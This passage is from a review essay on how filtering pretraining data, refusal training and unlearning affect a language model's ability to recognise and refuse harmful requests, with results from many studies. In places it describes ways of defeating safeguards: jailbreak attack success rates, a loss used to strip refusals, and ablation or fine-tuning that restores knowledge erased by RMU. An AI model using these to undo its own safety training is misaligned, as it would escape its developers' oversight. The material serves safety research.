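Filters also remove a lot of text that isn't toxic. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that the original version of C4 left out every page containing a word from a blocklist that included "sex". According to *Data Caricatures* (2025), the blocklist disproportionately removed African American English. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering the training data raised models' prediction loss more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in white-aligned English, and more on text about female actors than on text about male ones. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found the same pattern with other ways of reducing toxicity. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports, tested the filters they describe, and again found that filters reduced harmful content but also made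 vulnerable groups less visible.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretraining filters on sentences from the web. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, the filter based on a list of sexual words flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text they reviewed. That figure may overstate the problem, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

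These errors matter for recognition as well as fairness. A model probably needs examples of both insults against a group and neutral mentions of it to distinguish the two, and the filters remove many of the neutral mentions. Some of the loss in detection may therefore come from training on too little harmless text about these groups rather than too little abuse.

### Adding 4chan to clean data

Li and colleagues took the opposite approach and added toxic text to fairly clean data. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, on the same roughly 20 billion tokens of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained each version twice.

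Even the version without 4chan was probably trained on some toxic language. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that a word-list search found only 0.01% of C4 to be toxic, but that C4 contains 158,000 uses of possibly offensive terms for minorities.

To test detection, Li and colleagues gave each model four worked examples and asked whether statements from the ToxiGen dataset were toxic. Detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan text in the training data rose. General knowledge hardly changed. Among models trained on the same total number of tokens, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, stayed between 31.2% and 32.8%.

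The internal differences between the models were small. The researchers fitted a probe to each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, and compared the model trained without 4chan data to the one trained with 25% 4chan data. Average probe accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the second model (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18), though more of its heads reached unusually high accuracy. Among the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction, the researchers counted about 6 toxic items for the clean model and 11 for the other, so even the clean model had learned something about toxicity.

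4chan also differs from C4 in style. Li and colleagues did not train a model on harmless posts from a similar forum, so part of the improvement may come from training on informal language.

### Why a rare feature may be harder to isolate

Li and colleagues explain their results by superposition, the overlap between directions in a network with more features than dimensions. They propose that a feature that is rare in the training data ends up sharing much of its direction with more common ones. In symbols, the entanglement of feature *i*, with unit direction *vᵢ*, is

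*Eᵢ* = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*vᵢ · vⱼ*|

A direction's entanglement is 0 if it is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it points the same way as another direction or exactly the opposite way.

With more features than dimensions, some entanglement is unavoidable. For *N* features in *M* dimensions, a result called the Welch bound gives the minimum for the most entangled feature:

max *Eᵢ* ≥ √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*))

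The bound comes from adding up squared dot products. For *N* features in *M* dimensions, the squares of all *N*² dot products, including each direction's product with itself, must add up to at least *N*²/*M*. With 12 features in 4 dimensions, that minimum is 144/4 = 36. Each direction's product with itself is 1, which accounts for 12 of the 36. The other 132 squares must add up to at least 24, an average of about 0.182, so at least one of those dot products must be as large as the square root of 0.182, or about 0.43. Li and colleagues use the same figure as a minimum for the average entanglement.

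They tested the idea on a very small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with four-dimensional activations. They trained it on sequences from three repeating patterns of four symbols each, which gave 12 features. They made one pattern rarer than the others by varying amounts and trained ten copies of the network on each mixture. The features of the common patterns had an average entanglement of about 0.8, nearly twice the minimum, so the network did not spread its directions evenly. The rare pattern's features were even more entangled, but their entanglement fell towards the level of the others as the pattern became more common.

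Overlap like this would interfere with both detection and steering. Suppose toxicity has direction *v*, mentions of religion have direction *w*, and *v · w* is 0.8. A harmless text about religion with activations 5*w* then scores 5 × 0.8 = 4 for toxicity. Subtracting 5*v* to make the model less toxic also lowers its score for religion by 4. If *v · w* were 0.43, both effects would be about 2.

It is less clear that this happens in real language models. Nobody knows how many features Olmo-1B represents, and Li and colleagues did not measure how entangled toxicity is in it. Their evidence comes from the probes and from how easily they could make the models less toxic.

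### Toxicity before and after steering

The models trained with 4chan data wrote more toxic text by default, but became less toxic than the clean model once the researchers tried to correct them. The simplest correction was an instruction in the prompt to be respectful. The researchers also steered the models by shifting activations away from toxicity in the 30 attention heads with the most accurate probes, and tried supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

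The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is a Perspective API score from 0 to 100 for text the models wrote in response to ToxiGen and to RealToxicityPrompts, a set of openings chosen to draw out toxic continuations. The last two columns show prediction loss on ordinary web text. This loss rises when a correction damages the model.

| Correction | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
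|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

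Comparing the models at equal steering strengths makes the 4chan model look better than it should, because medium and strong steering damaged it more than the clean model. This extra damage is odd if the 4chan model's toxicity direction really is less entangled. With medium steering, the 4chan model's loss was about as high as the clean model's with strong steering. In that comparison, the 4chan model was still far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but no longer had an advantage on RealToxicityPrompts. Weak steering and preference training give clearer support, since the 4chan model became less toxic on both tests with almost no extra damage.

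With more than 10% 4chan text, steered models became more toxic again, but they were still less toxic than the steered clean model. Li and colleagues call 10% a sweet spot for models of this size and advise developers to find the best percentage for their own models by experiment.

Without steering, attacks using optimized strings of characters succeeded on 80% of harmful requests for the clean model and 82% for the 4chan model. Strong steering cut these rates to 46% and 38.5%, respectively. The gap between the steered models is only 15 of 200 requests and could be due to chance.

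### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

A model can also learn about harm from text that explains it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model rewrite those rated 1 to 3 so they explained the risks or the context. One page showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota with almost no comment. The new version was a conversation in which a parent tells a child what lynchings were and connects them to racism.

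For pages rated 4 or 5, the researchers generated dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. They then turned these dialogues into articles about the ethics involved, and they call these articles moral education.

They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of this material and gave them the same safety training. Then they fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. Each row after the second adds material to the mixture in the row above.

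| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| All pages, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| With moral education | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. But they measured compliance only after the maths training, which had weakened the models' refusals. Right after safety training, the model pretrained on unfiltered data had complied with almost no harmful requests. So the comparison mostly measures how well refusals last, and the filtered model may have recognized harmful requests it answered.

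The effect of the rewritten pages is more relevant to the original worry. A model trained on explanations in place of the original harmful pages complied less often than a model trained on the originals. This suggests that a model can learn what it needs from text about harm, which counts against the weaker version of the worry, at least as a claim about refusal. The refusal dialogues are less informative here because they contain harmful requests and directly train the behaviour that the test measures.

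Maini and colleagues also trained the model on harmful passages with a warning marker inserted at about 5% of positions, chosen at random, so that it learned to predict the marker near harmful content. When the model later wrote an answer, a search procedure repeatedly compared several possible continuations and discarded the half most likely to lead to the marker. This cut harmful compliance to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the marker only after pretraining. The procedure uses the model's own recognition of harm to screen its answers, and that recognition was evidently more reliable when the model had learned it during pretraining.

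Maini and colleagues found no increase in over-refusal from this safety material when they tested the models on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics.

### When in pretraining to add the safety material

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same material to study when to introduce it. They pretrained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, beginning with safe text only. They introduced the rewritten pages and refusal dialogues, with or without the warning markers, at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or not at all.

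The models trained only on safe text were the least safe immediately after pretraining. With ordinary text generation, the safest models received the new material after 20% or 60% of pretraining. After fine-tuning on maths problems, introducing the material at around 20% worked best. The search procedure that avoids the warning marker worked best when the markers had been present from the beginning of pretraining.

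Any general knowledge lost through filtering is probably not why the safe-only models did badly. They answered only 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for models that received the new material from the start. But the models that received it after 60% of training scored 5.8% and were still among the safest.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn shallow rules about safety if it is trained on safety material before it has a basic grasp of language, but they did not test this explanation. Starting later also meant less safety material overall, so timing and amount changed together. Amount alone can't explain the results, though, because the models trained on the most safety material weren't always the safest.

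The researchers also tested recognition directly, with probes that separated safe web text from harmful text. The probes did better when the safety material began earlier. Without warning markers the differences were slight, and even models trained only on safe text separated the two kinds nearly as well as the others. An early start helped more with markers, but the markers and the probes' labels came from closely related safety ratings, so the probes may have partly detected what the model had learned about the marker.

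The models whose activations best separated safe from harmful text were not the ones that behaved most safely in ordinary use. This fits the results on harmless fine-tuning, where models kept the distinction between harmful and harmless requests but stopped acting on it.

### Unsafe images without unsafe examples

A model trained on filtered data can also still produce the kind of content that the filtering was meant to prevent. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with 1.2 billion parameters on about 8 million captioned images and varied the share that a classifier had labelled unsafe. They gave each version of the model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were meant to draw out violence, nudity, hateful scenes or other unsafe content.

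When the training data contained no images labelled unsafe, 16.6% of the outputs were still unsafe. The figure rose to 20.6% with 1.2% unsafe training images and to 26.4% with 9.6%. On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, around 1% of outputs were unsafe, whatever the training data.

The classifier could have missed some unsafe training images. To check, the researchers retrained the model on only the images that four different classifiers all considered safe, which lowered the figure only to 13.6%. Training on filtered web images instead of the AI-generated ones used in the main experiment raised it to 23.1%. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the model can combine individually safe elements into an unsafe picture. For example, a model that has seen knives, blood and people in separate images may be able to show a stabbing.

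Filtering the images did not remove all of the system's information about harm. The generator also relied on a separate text encoder, a network that turns the prompt into numbers, and the filtering did not change what that encoder had learned. Replacing it with an encoder trained to ignore unsafe concepts lowered the rate of unsafe outputs to 9.6%.

The study measured what the model produced, so it is not direct evidence about recognition. Still, if a model can build a harmful scene from harmless parts, a language model could plausibly understand a harmful request in a similar way, from what it knows about the people, objects and actions involved. Filtering had the clearest effect on nudity and sexual content, while hateful and self-harm images showed no clear relationship with the share of unsafe training data. The researchers suggest that a model has to be trained on images of nudity to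 depict it, whereas whether a scene is hateful depends more on context.

### Larger models and other harms

All the language models in these experiments have fewer than two billion parameters, far fewer than the models most people use. There are two reasons to expect larger models to lose less from filtering. They are better at inferring what a text implies, which is why Wu expected filtering to work less well over time. They also have more dimensions, so their features don't have to overlap as much as those in the tiny transformer. The Welch bound, the minimum for the largest overlap between features, is never higher than 1/√*M* in *M* dimensions, which is 0.5 for four dimensions and about 0.03 for a thousand. Features can overlap more than this minimum, so toxicity could still be heavily entangled in a large model.

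In the image study's one small test of scale, with fully filtered data, a generator three times as large produced about as many unsafe images as the smaller one (16.3% against 16.6%). That result concerns generation, and a threefold increase is small compared with the difference in size between the models in these experiments and the largest language models.

A larger dataset may not make up for filtering either. The image generator's outputs were unsafe 20.6% of the time when its training data contained 96,000 unsafe images among 8 million, and 26.2% of the time when it contained the same number among one million. If language models also respond mainly to proportions, a model would not learn much more from the toxic text that slips through a filter just because the dataset is bigger.

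The results are harder to extend to other kinds of harm, which toxicity filters mostly don't target. When Stranisci and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on sentences that had passed all four filters, about two thirds of its warnings concerned intellectual property or privacy, and another 6.7% concerned weapons. Toxicity-filtered training data may therefore still contain plenty of text about these harms, including text that would help someone cause them.

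Toxicity is unusual because the harm is in the language itself. An abusive post is an example of what a model has to recognize, so removing such posts removes the most direct evidence of what abuse looks like. Toxicity is also more a propensity than a body of knowledge. A developer filtering out hazardous knowledge mainly wants to remove working procedures, and could keep the news reports that show what the harm is.

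## Training refusal in models that lack dangerous knowledge

A developer who filters hazardous knowledge out of pretraining data still has to decide how the model should respond when someone asks for it. Without further training, the model may generate a false answer. When Rathi and Radford asked one of their filtered models how adults usually get botulism, a rare kind of poisoning, its output listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. That answer is little use to an attacker, but it could mislead an ordinary user, so a refusal would be better. To refuse reliably, the model has to recognize questions about a field it has learned almost nothing about.

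### Removing medicine

Rathi and Radford pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They tried to filter out medicine but keep neighbouring subjects such as biology. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medicine, but not public health or epidemiology, so the models could still learn that diseases spread and kill people.

The researchers compared filtering by document with filtering by token. The document filter dropped 18% of the documents, although only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. It also left a lot of medical content in the training data, because 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token. The token filter acted only on the medical tokens. It either left them in the text without training the model to predict them (loss masking) or hid them from the model (removal).

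To measure how much medicine a model had lost, Rathi and Radford compared the computing power they had spent on training it, *C*, with the amount *C₀* that an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well:

slowdown = *C* / *C₀*

For the largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Larger models were also trained on proportionally more data, so training compute grew roughly with the square of model size. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so after token removal the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with roughly 22 million parameters. After document filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model with about 330 million. Both filters had a larger effect on larger models.

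The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in other subjects barely changed, apart from a slight drop in biology after token filtering. On free-response health questions, the token-filtered models were correct roughly 10 to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model.

### Refusal training after filtering

Rathi and Radford first checked whether the filtered models could still recognize medical text. They fitted linear probes to tell medical tokens from other tokens. The probes did somewhat worse on small token-filtered models than on unfiltered ones, but the gap closed as model size increased.

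The researchers then trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models, which could already chat, to refuse medical questions. The training data combined HealthSearchQA, a set of health questions people often type into search engines, with everyday instructions from Alpaca. The models had to refuse the health questions in one sentence and respond to the other prompts normally. The researchers tested the models on unseen prompts from both sets, had another language model count the refusals, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

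| Filter | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | about twice as many as the unfiltered model | no notable increase |
| Loss masking | slightly fewer than the unfiltered model | no notable increase |
| Document filtering | only slightly more often than other questions | only slightly less often than health questions |

In a second version, the models had to produce a single refusal token instead of a sentence. The model trained with token removal again refused many more health questions than the unfiltered model. The loss-masking model refused about as many as the unfiltered model, and the document-filtering model refused slightly fewer but no longer refused many questions on other topics.

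If token removal doubled the refusal rate, the unfiltered model could have refused at most about half of the health questions. It had the most medical knowledge and had received the same refusal training, so knowledge of a field does not guarantee refusal in it. Refusal also did not improve steadily as knowledge fell. The document-filtered model had less medical knowledge than the unfiltered model and more than either token-filtered model, but it was the worst at identifying which questions to refuse.

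This counts against the stronger version of the worry, that a model needs hazardous knowledge to recognize and refuse harmful requests. But the test was easy in that the models could use topic to tell health questions from other requests. They never had to refuse a dangerous medical question and answer a similar harmless one, and Rathi and Radford did not report how often the models refused questions about biology.

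### Unfamiliarity as the cue

Rathi and Radford suspect that the filtered models merely separate tokens they were trained on from tokens they weren't. They consider this much simpler than recognizing toxicity, because the words in an abusive post also occur in harmless text.

The idea fits the differences between the filters, because less familiar words mark a question as medical more clearly. After token removal, medical words are almost new to the model. After loss masking, the model has read them, and after document filtering, it has trained on many of them in the remaining documents.

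A model that relies on this cue should have trouble telling topics within the filtered field apart, since all of them are unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford tested this by fitting probes to distinguish neurology papers from infectious disease papers. The probes did substantially worse on token-filtered models than on unfiltered or document-filtered ones, although all the models separated either subject from non-medical text about equally well. So a developer might be able to make a token-filtered model refuse medicine as a whole, but not infectious disease alone. Rathi and Radford ran this test only on their smallest models, and larger ones might do better.

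An earlier experiment explains how unfamiliarity could come to trigger refusals. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argued that a model falls back on a blind guess when a question goes beyond its knowledge. Suppose the fine-tuning data contain *n* unfamiliar questions with target responses *s₁* to *sₙ*, and the model cannot connect any of these questions with its own answer. It then does best by learning a single set of probabilities *P* that minimizes

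−[log *P*(*s₁*) + … + log *P*(*sₙ*)]

Training loss is lowest when the model gives each response a probability equal to its share of the unfamiliar examples. The best guess is therefore always to refuse if all of those examples are refusals, and to refuse half the time if half of them are.

Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with trivia questions. They judged each question's familiarity by sampling 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counting the wrong ones. In one version of the training data, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". In another, they spread the same number of these replies at random over all the questions. The model trained on the first version gave this reply more often as questions became less familiar, while the model trained on the second gave it about equally often regardless of familiarity.

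In Rathi and Radford's refusal training, the health questions were unfamiliar to the filtered models and always came with a refusal. A model trained this way might also refuse harmless questions about other subjects that were rare in its training data, such as a minor medieval war. The Alpaca instructions would not reveal this over-refusal, because most of them concern ordinary subjects. A developer could add harmless questions about obscure subjects, with normal answers, to the training data. Unfamiliarity alone would then no longer distinguish the questions the model should refuse.

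A model that relied on unfamiliarity to decide what to refuse would also miss dangerous requests in everyday language. A question about slipping something into a colleague's drink unnoticed contains no technical terms, so removing medical or chemical knowledge from the training data would not make it unfamiliar.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals due to lack of knowledge with refusals due to harm. They wrote 213 sets of four similar requests. In each set, one request concerned something fictional or otherwise unknowable, and another concerned a real but sensitive target, such as a private person's phone number. Each of these two had a harmless counterpart that the model could answer. In six models, the shift in activations from an answerable request to an unknowable one pointed in much the same direction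 as the shift from a harmless request to a harmful one, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where the two shifts were most similar.

A probe trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones also identified unknowable requests with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained to identify unknowable requests identified harmful ones with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. No subject had been filtered out of these models' training data, so the harmful requests were familiar to them. The result still suggests that a model that has learned to decline what it doesn't know won't automatically decline familiar requests that are harmful.

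### Refusing some questions in a field and answering others

Filtered models seem to have trouble drawing distinctions within the field that was filtered out, and some evidence suggests that knowledge of the field helps. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) trained models to refuse questions from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology, while still answering ordinary virology questions. Experts wrote the test as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and its questions overlap with ordinary virology.

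After standard refusal training, Qwen2.5 14B learned to refuse the WMDP-Bio questions but also refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions. Lee and colleagues then tried a method they call token inoculation. They continued pretraining the model on biology papers with a special token in front of each hazardous sentence, then fine-tuned it to give the hazardous answer when the token was present and to refuse the same question when it was absent. Users never see the token, so the model should refuse their hazardous questions. This version refused only 33 of the 166 virology questions.

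The researchers measured how selective the refusals were by comparing the refusal rate on ordinary virology questions, *r_v*, with the rate on hazardous ones, *r_h*:

selectivity = 1 − *r_v* / *r_h*

When the models had to write their own answers, standard refusal training led to refusal rates of 48.2% and 94.7%, for a selectivity of 0.49. With token inoculation, the rates were 30.1% and 87.9%, for a selectivity of 0.66.

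To test whether knowledge was responsible, Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers among the hazardous training examples from 30% to 100%. Models that answered more hazardous questions correctly with the token after training also refused more selectively without it. The rank correlation was 0.54 over 24 training runs. The researchers conclude that the more a model knows about the hazardous field, the more precisely it refuses.

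That conclusion needs qualification, because the model that received standard refusal training started with the same knowledge and still refused most of the virology questions, so knowledge alone was not enough. Training on many wrong answers also taught the model falsehoods about a subject it already knew, which is different from never having learned the subject. But the result agrees with Rathi and Radford's probes on neurology and infectious disease. A model may need little knowledge to recognize a field and much more to decide which questions within it are dangerous.

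### Filtering out biothreat knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI and its partners, including the UK AI Security Institute, removed material much closer to what developers worry about. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and tried to filter out the knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests. The benchmark's topics include bioweapons, techniques for editing viral genomes, and pathogens altered to make them more dangerous.

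The stronger of the two filters dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. In the final stage, the weaker filter used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the keywords had flagged, so it removed only 4.96%.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They scored at chance on a version of WMDP-Bio that does not let the model choose from a list of answers. They also remained far behind the unfiltered model through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. Safeguards that EleutherAI added to a finished model failed after much less fine-tuning.

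*Deep Ignorance* does not show whether models that lack dangerous knowledge can learn to refuse, because EleutherAI did not train its filtered models to follow instructions. It does offer some indirect evidence about recognition, because EleutherAI also applied circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on unwanted text while keeping them unchanged on other text. This made the filtered models much worse at answering biothreat questions, even when the prompt contained the answer. Circuit breaking can work selectively only if the model's activations differ between the two kinds of text, so the filtered models must have been able to learn some distinction between them. However, the models had examples of biothreat text to learn from during circuit breaking, and the distinction may be one of topic rather than harm.

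### Harmful information in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned in pretraining if the user pastes it into the prompt or the model can find it through a search tool. To test this, EleutherAI took 1,000 abstracts from papers on biothreat-related subjects and had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts without the abstract but trivial with it.

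The filtered models did badly without the abstracts and well with them. They had evidently kept enough general reading ability to use information about a subject they had barely encountered. Filtering combined with circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards worked when EleutherAI fine-tuned the models on biothreat text and then gave them the abstracts.

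Filtering therefore does not remove the need for refusal. If a model can use a hazardous paper it is given, the developer has to get it to recognize and refuse the request. The model's unfamiliarity with the material might still help, depending on what it has learned. A model that refuses because a text contains words it never trained on should also refuse when the user supplies a paper full of such words. But if it refuses because it doesn't know the answer, as in Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment, supplying the answer could stop it from refusing. Rathi and Radford tested their refusal-trained models only on bare questions, so their results do not distinguish between these possibilities.

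Rathi and Radford argue that even if a capable model can work around its ignorance, it would have to reason at length about the missing subject, and this written reasoning would make the harmful purpose easier for a monitor to spot.

### Propensities and knowledge

Filtering out toxic and generally harmful text sometimes made models harder to keep safe, which seems to conflict with EleutherAI's results. EleutherAI suggests that the results differ because the two kinds of filtering remove different things. In this view, training on harmful text helps a model resist bad propensities, such as writing abuse or trying to comply with harmful requests, which don't require precise knowledge. Scientific and technical facts are precise and come from a small share of the training documents, so a developer can remove them without the same drawback.

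This hypothesis is partly about how well filtering works, and on that point the medical results agree with *Deep Ignorance*. To catch up with the unfiltered model, Rathi and Radford's largest model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much medical fine-tuning text as a model that had unlearned medicine with RMU. EleutherAI also tested models that Maini and colleagues had pretrained on data filtered for harmful content in general. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. This is what one would expect if a model can regain a harmful propensity without seeing the text that was filtered out.

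The evidence is mixed for the other part, that a model can learn to refuse without the knowledge. Token removal removed the most medical knowledge and produced the best refusals, which fits. The poor result for document filtering fits less well, since a lack of knowledge shouldn't matter there either. But a need for knowledge can't explain the pattern, because the document-filtered model knew more than the token-filtered ones and refused less well. How sharply the filter separates medicine from everything else may matter more than how much the model knows. Document filtering blurs this boundary because it leaves medical terms in many of the remaining texts and removes a lot of ordinary language along with the medicine.

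Medicine is also an imperfect test of a claim about harm, because the health questions were harmless. The models only had to learn that the subject was off limits, not why anyone would want them to refuse, so the experiment can't show whether a model without hazardous knowledge would still understand what makes a request harmful. A closer test would train a model like EleutherAI's to refuse harmful requests, then ask it pairs of questions about the same virus, one about making it spread more easily and one about how a vaccine protects against it.

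Real requests also involve both knowledge and propensities. Someone who asks for help with a pathogen wants technical facts, but whether the model tries to help is a propensity. Filtering the training data can make the model's help useless to an attacker, but the developer still has to train the model to refuse.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filtering depends on finding the unwanted text before training. An alternative is to let the model learn from it but confine what it learns to weights that the developer can later delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a method of this kind called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject and treat the training text in three ways:

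- Text that a classifier labels as belonging to the subject updates only the reserved weights.
- Text that clearly belongs elsewhere passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so that the other weights learn to work without them.
- The remaining text trains the whole network as usual.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero for good.

Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general ability, the model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data. The method needed about 5% more computing power than ordinary training to reach the same general ability. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on biology, it took 350 steps to match a model trained on unfiltered data, the same number as after strict filtering and seven times as many as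 after RMU.

The method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. Once the reserved weights begin to specialize in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly updates them too. Shilov and colleagues expect the method, like filtering, to be vulnerable when the prompt supplies the missing information.

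A later version puts each subject in a separate module that the developer can switch on or off. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) applied it to virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. A company could then switch the virology module on for trusted virologists and off for everyone else.

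Such models would also be useful for testing whether refusal requires hazardous knowledge, because the same network can run with or without it. Researchers could train refusal with the module switched on, so that the model can use its knowledge to learn fine distinctions, then switch the module off and check whether the model still makes those distinctions. Roland and colleagues do not know how their method interacts with safety training, which could strengthen or weaken the separation between modules.

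## Erasing dangerous knowledge from a finished model

Filtering and removable modules only help developers who plan for them before pretraining. For a finished model, the alternative is unlearning, which involves extra training that can change what the model refuses as well as what it knows. Two unlearning methods removed similar amounts of weapons-related biology knowledge from the same chat model, but one version still refused 98% of harmful requests and the other refused none. The loss of knowledge therefore can't be the only thing that determines whether refusal survives. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model that stops refusing after unlearning still recognizes harm.

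### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the WMDP questions and Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method that fine-tunes a model on two sets of text. The forget set covers the unwanted subjects and includes biology papers and computer security documents from the web. The retain set is ordinary text from Wikipedia.

For each token, let *h* be the original model's activations at one chosen layer and *h′* the activations of the model in training. RMU also picks a random direction *u* of length 1, which it keeps fixed, and a large number *c*. It then minimizes

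*L* = (average of ‖*h′* − *cu*‖² over the forget set) + *α* × (average of ‖*h′* − *h*‖² over the retain set)

The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards the meaningless vector *cu*, so that later layers receive little usable information. The second term penalizes any change to the activations on ordinary text, and *α* sets the weight of that penalty.

Suppose the activations have two dimensions, *u* is (0.6, −0.8) and *c* is 10, so the target is (6, −8). A token in a hazardous paper has activations (3, 4), which gives a forget loss of (3 − 6)² + (4 + 8)² = 153. Moving these activations to the target would cut that loss to zero. If the same weight changes also shift a Wikipedia token from (2, 1) to (2.5, 1), the retain loss is 0.25. With *α* at 100, this adds 25, so the total loss still falls from 153 to 25. A change that moved only the hazardous token's activations would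 lower it further.

In the first version of the method, Li and colleagues used a target direction that had a meaning. They subtracted the activations for "You are an expert at bioterrorism" from those for "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and pushed the model's activations on hazardous text in the resulting direction. They later replaced this direction with the random vector.

Wikipedia articles do little to distinguish hazardous virology from ordinary virology. RMU mostly preserved accuracy in college biology and computer science, but accuracy in virology and computer security fell sharply.

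### What the model writes about an erased subject

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, asked the chat model Zephyr 7B for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a common drug. The original model named one, but the RMU version wrote "The" and then a long run of blank lines. At layer 8, where the training had applied the loss, its activations diverged from the original's and became much larger. Arditi and Chughtai describe this as flooding the model with "junk". When they ablated the junk direction, the model wrote fluently again, but it answered that no such mutation was known. Ablation or further training can often recover erased knowledge, however, so a low test score doesn't show that the facts are gone from the weights.

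When a model responds with gibberish instead of a refusal, the user doesn't learn that the request was harmful or that the model declined it. A student with a legitimate question about the flu may get the same blank lines as an attacker.

In the comments on the post, one author compared refusal to a classifier in front of the model, which a jailbreak can trick, and said that unlearning interferes with the underlying capability. But RMU also needs something like a classifier. Like circuit breaking, it can be selective only if the model already distinguishes hazardous text from other text. The model also loses knowledge of ordinary virology, which suggests that it makes this distinction largely by topic.

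### Other ways to unlearn

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by minimizing log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to a hazardous text. Because log *p* has no lower limit, training can keep lowering it to the point of ruining the model. A variant called GradDiff adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the hazardous text as a dispreferred answer. Mushtaq and colleagues used the same loss to remove refusals. With *β* = 1, the loss simplifies to 2 log(1 + *p*/*p₀*), which can't fall below zero. Here *p* is the model's current probability of writing the text and *p₀* is the original model's. Once a text is a thousand times less likely than before, making it another thousand times less likely lowers the gradient-ascent loss by 6.9 but the NPO loss by only 0.002. NPO therefore does little to reduce a text's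 probability further once the model has become unlikely to write it.

Other methods train the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the unwanted subject. They change the model's answers without directly disturbing its activations, and if the training succeeds, those answers should at least be readable.

### Refusal in six unlearned models

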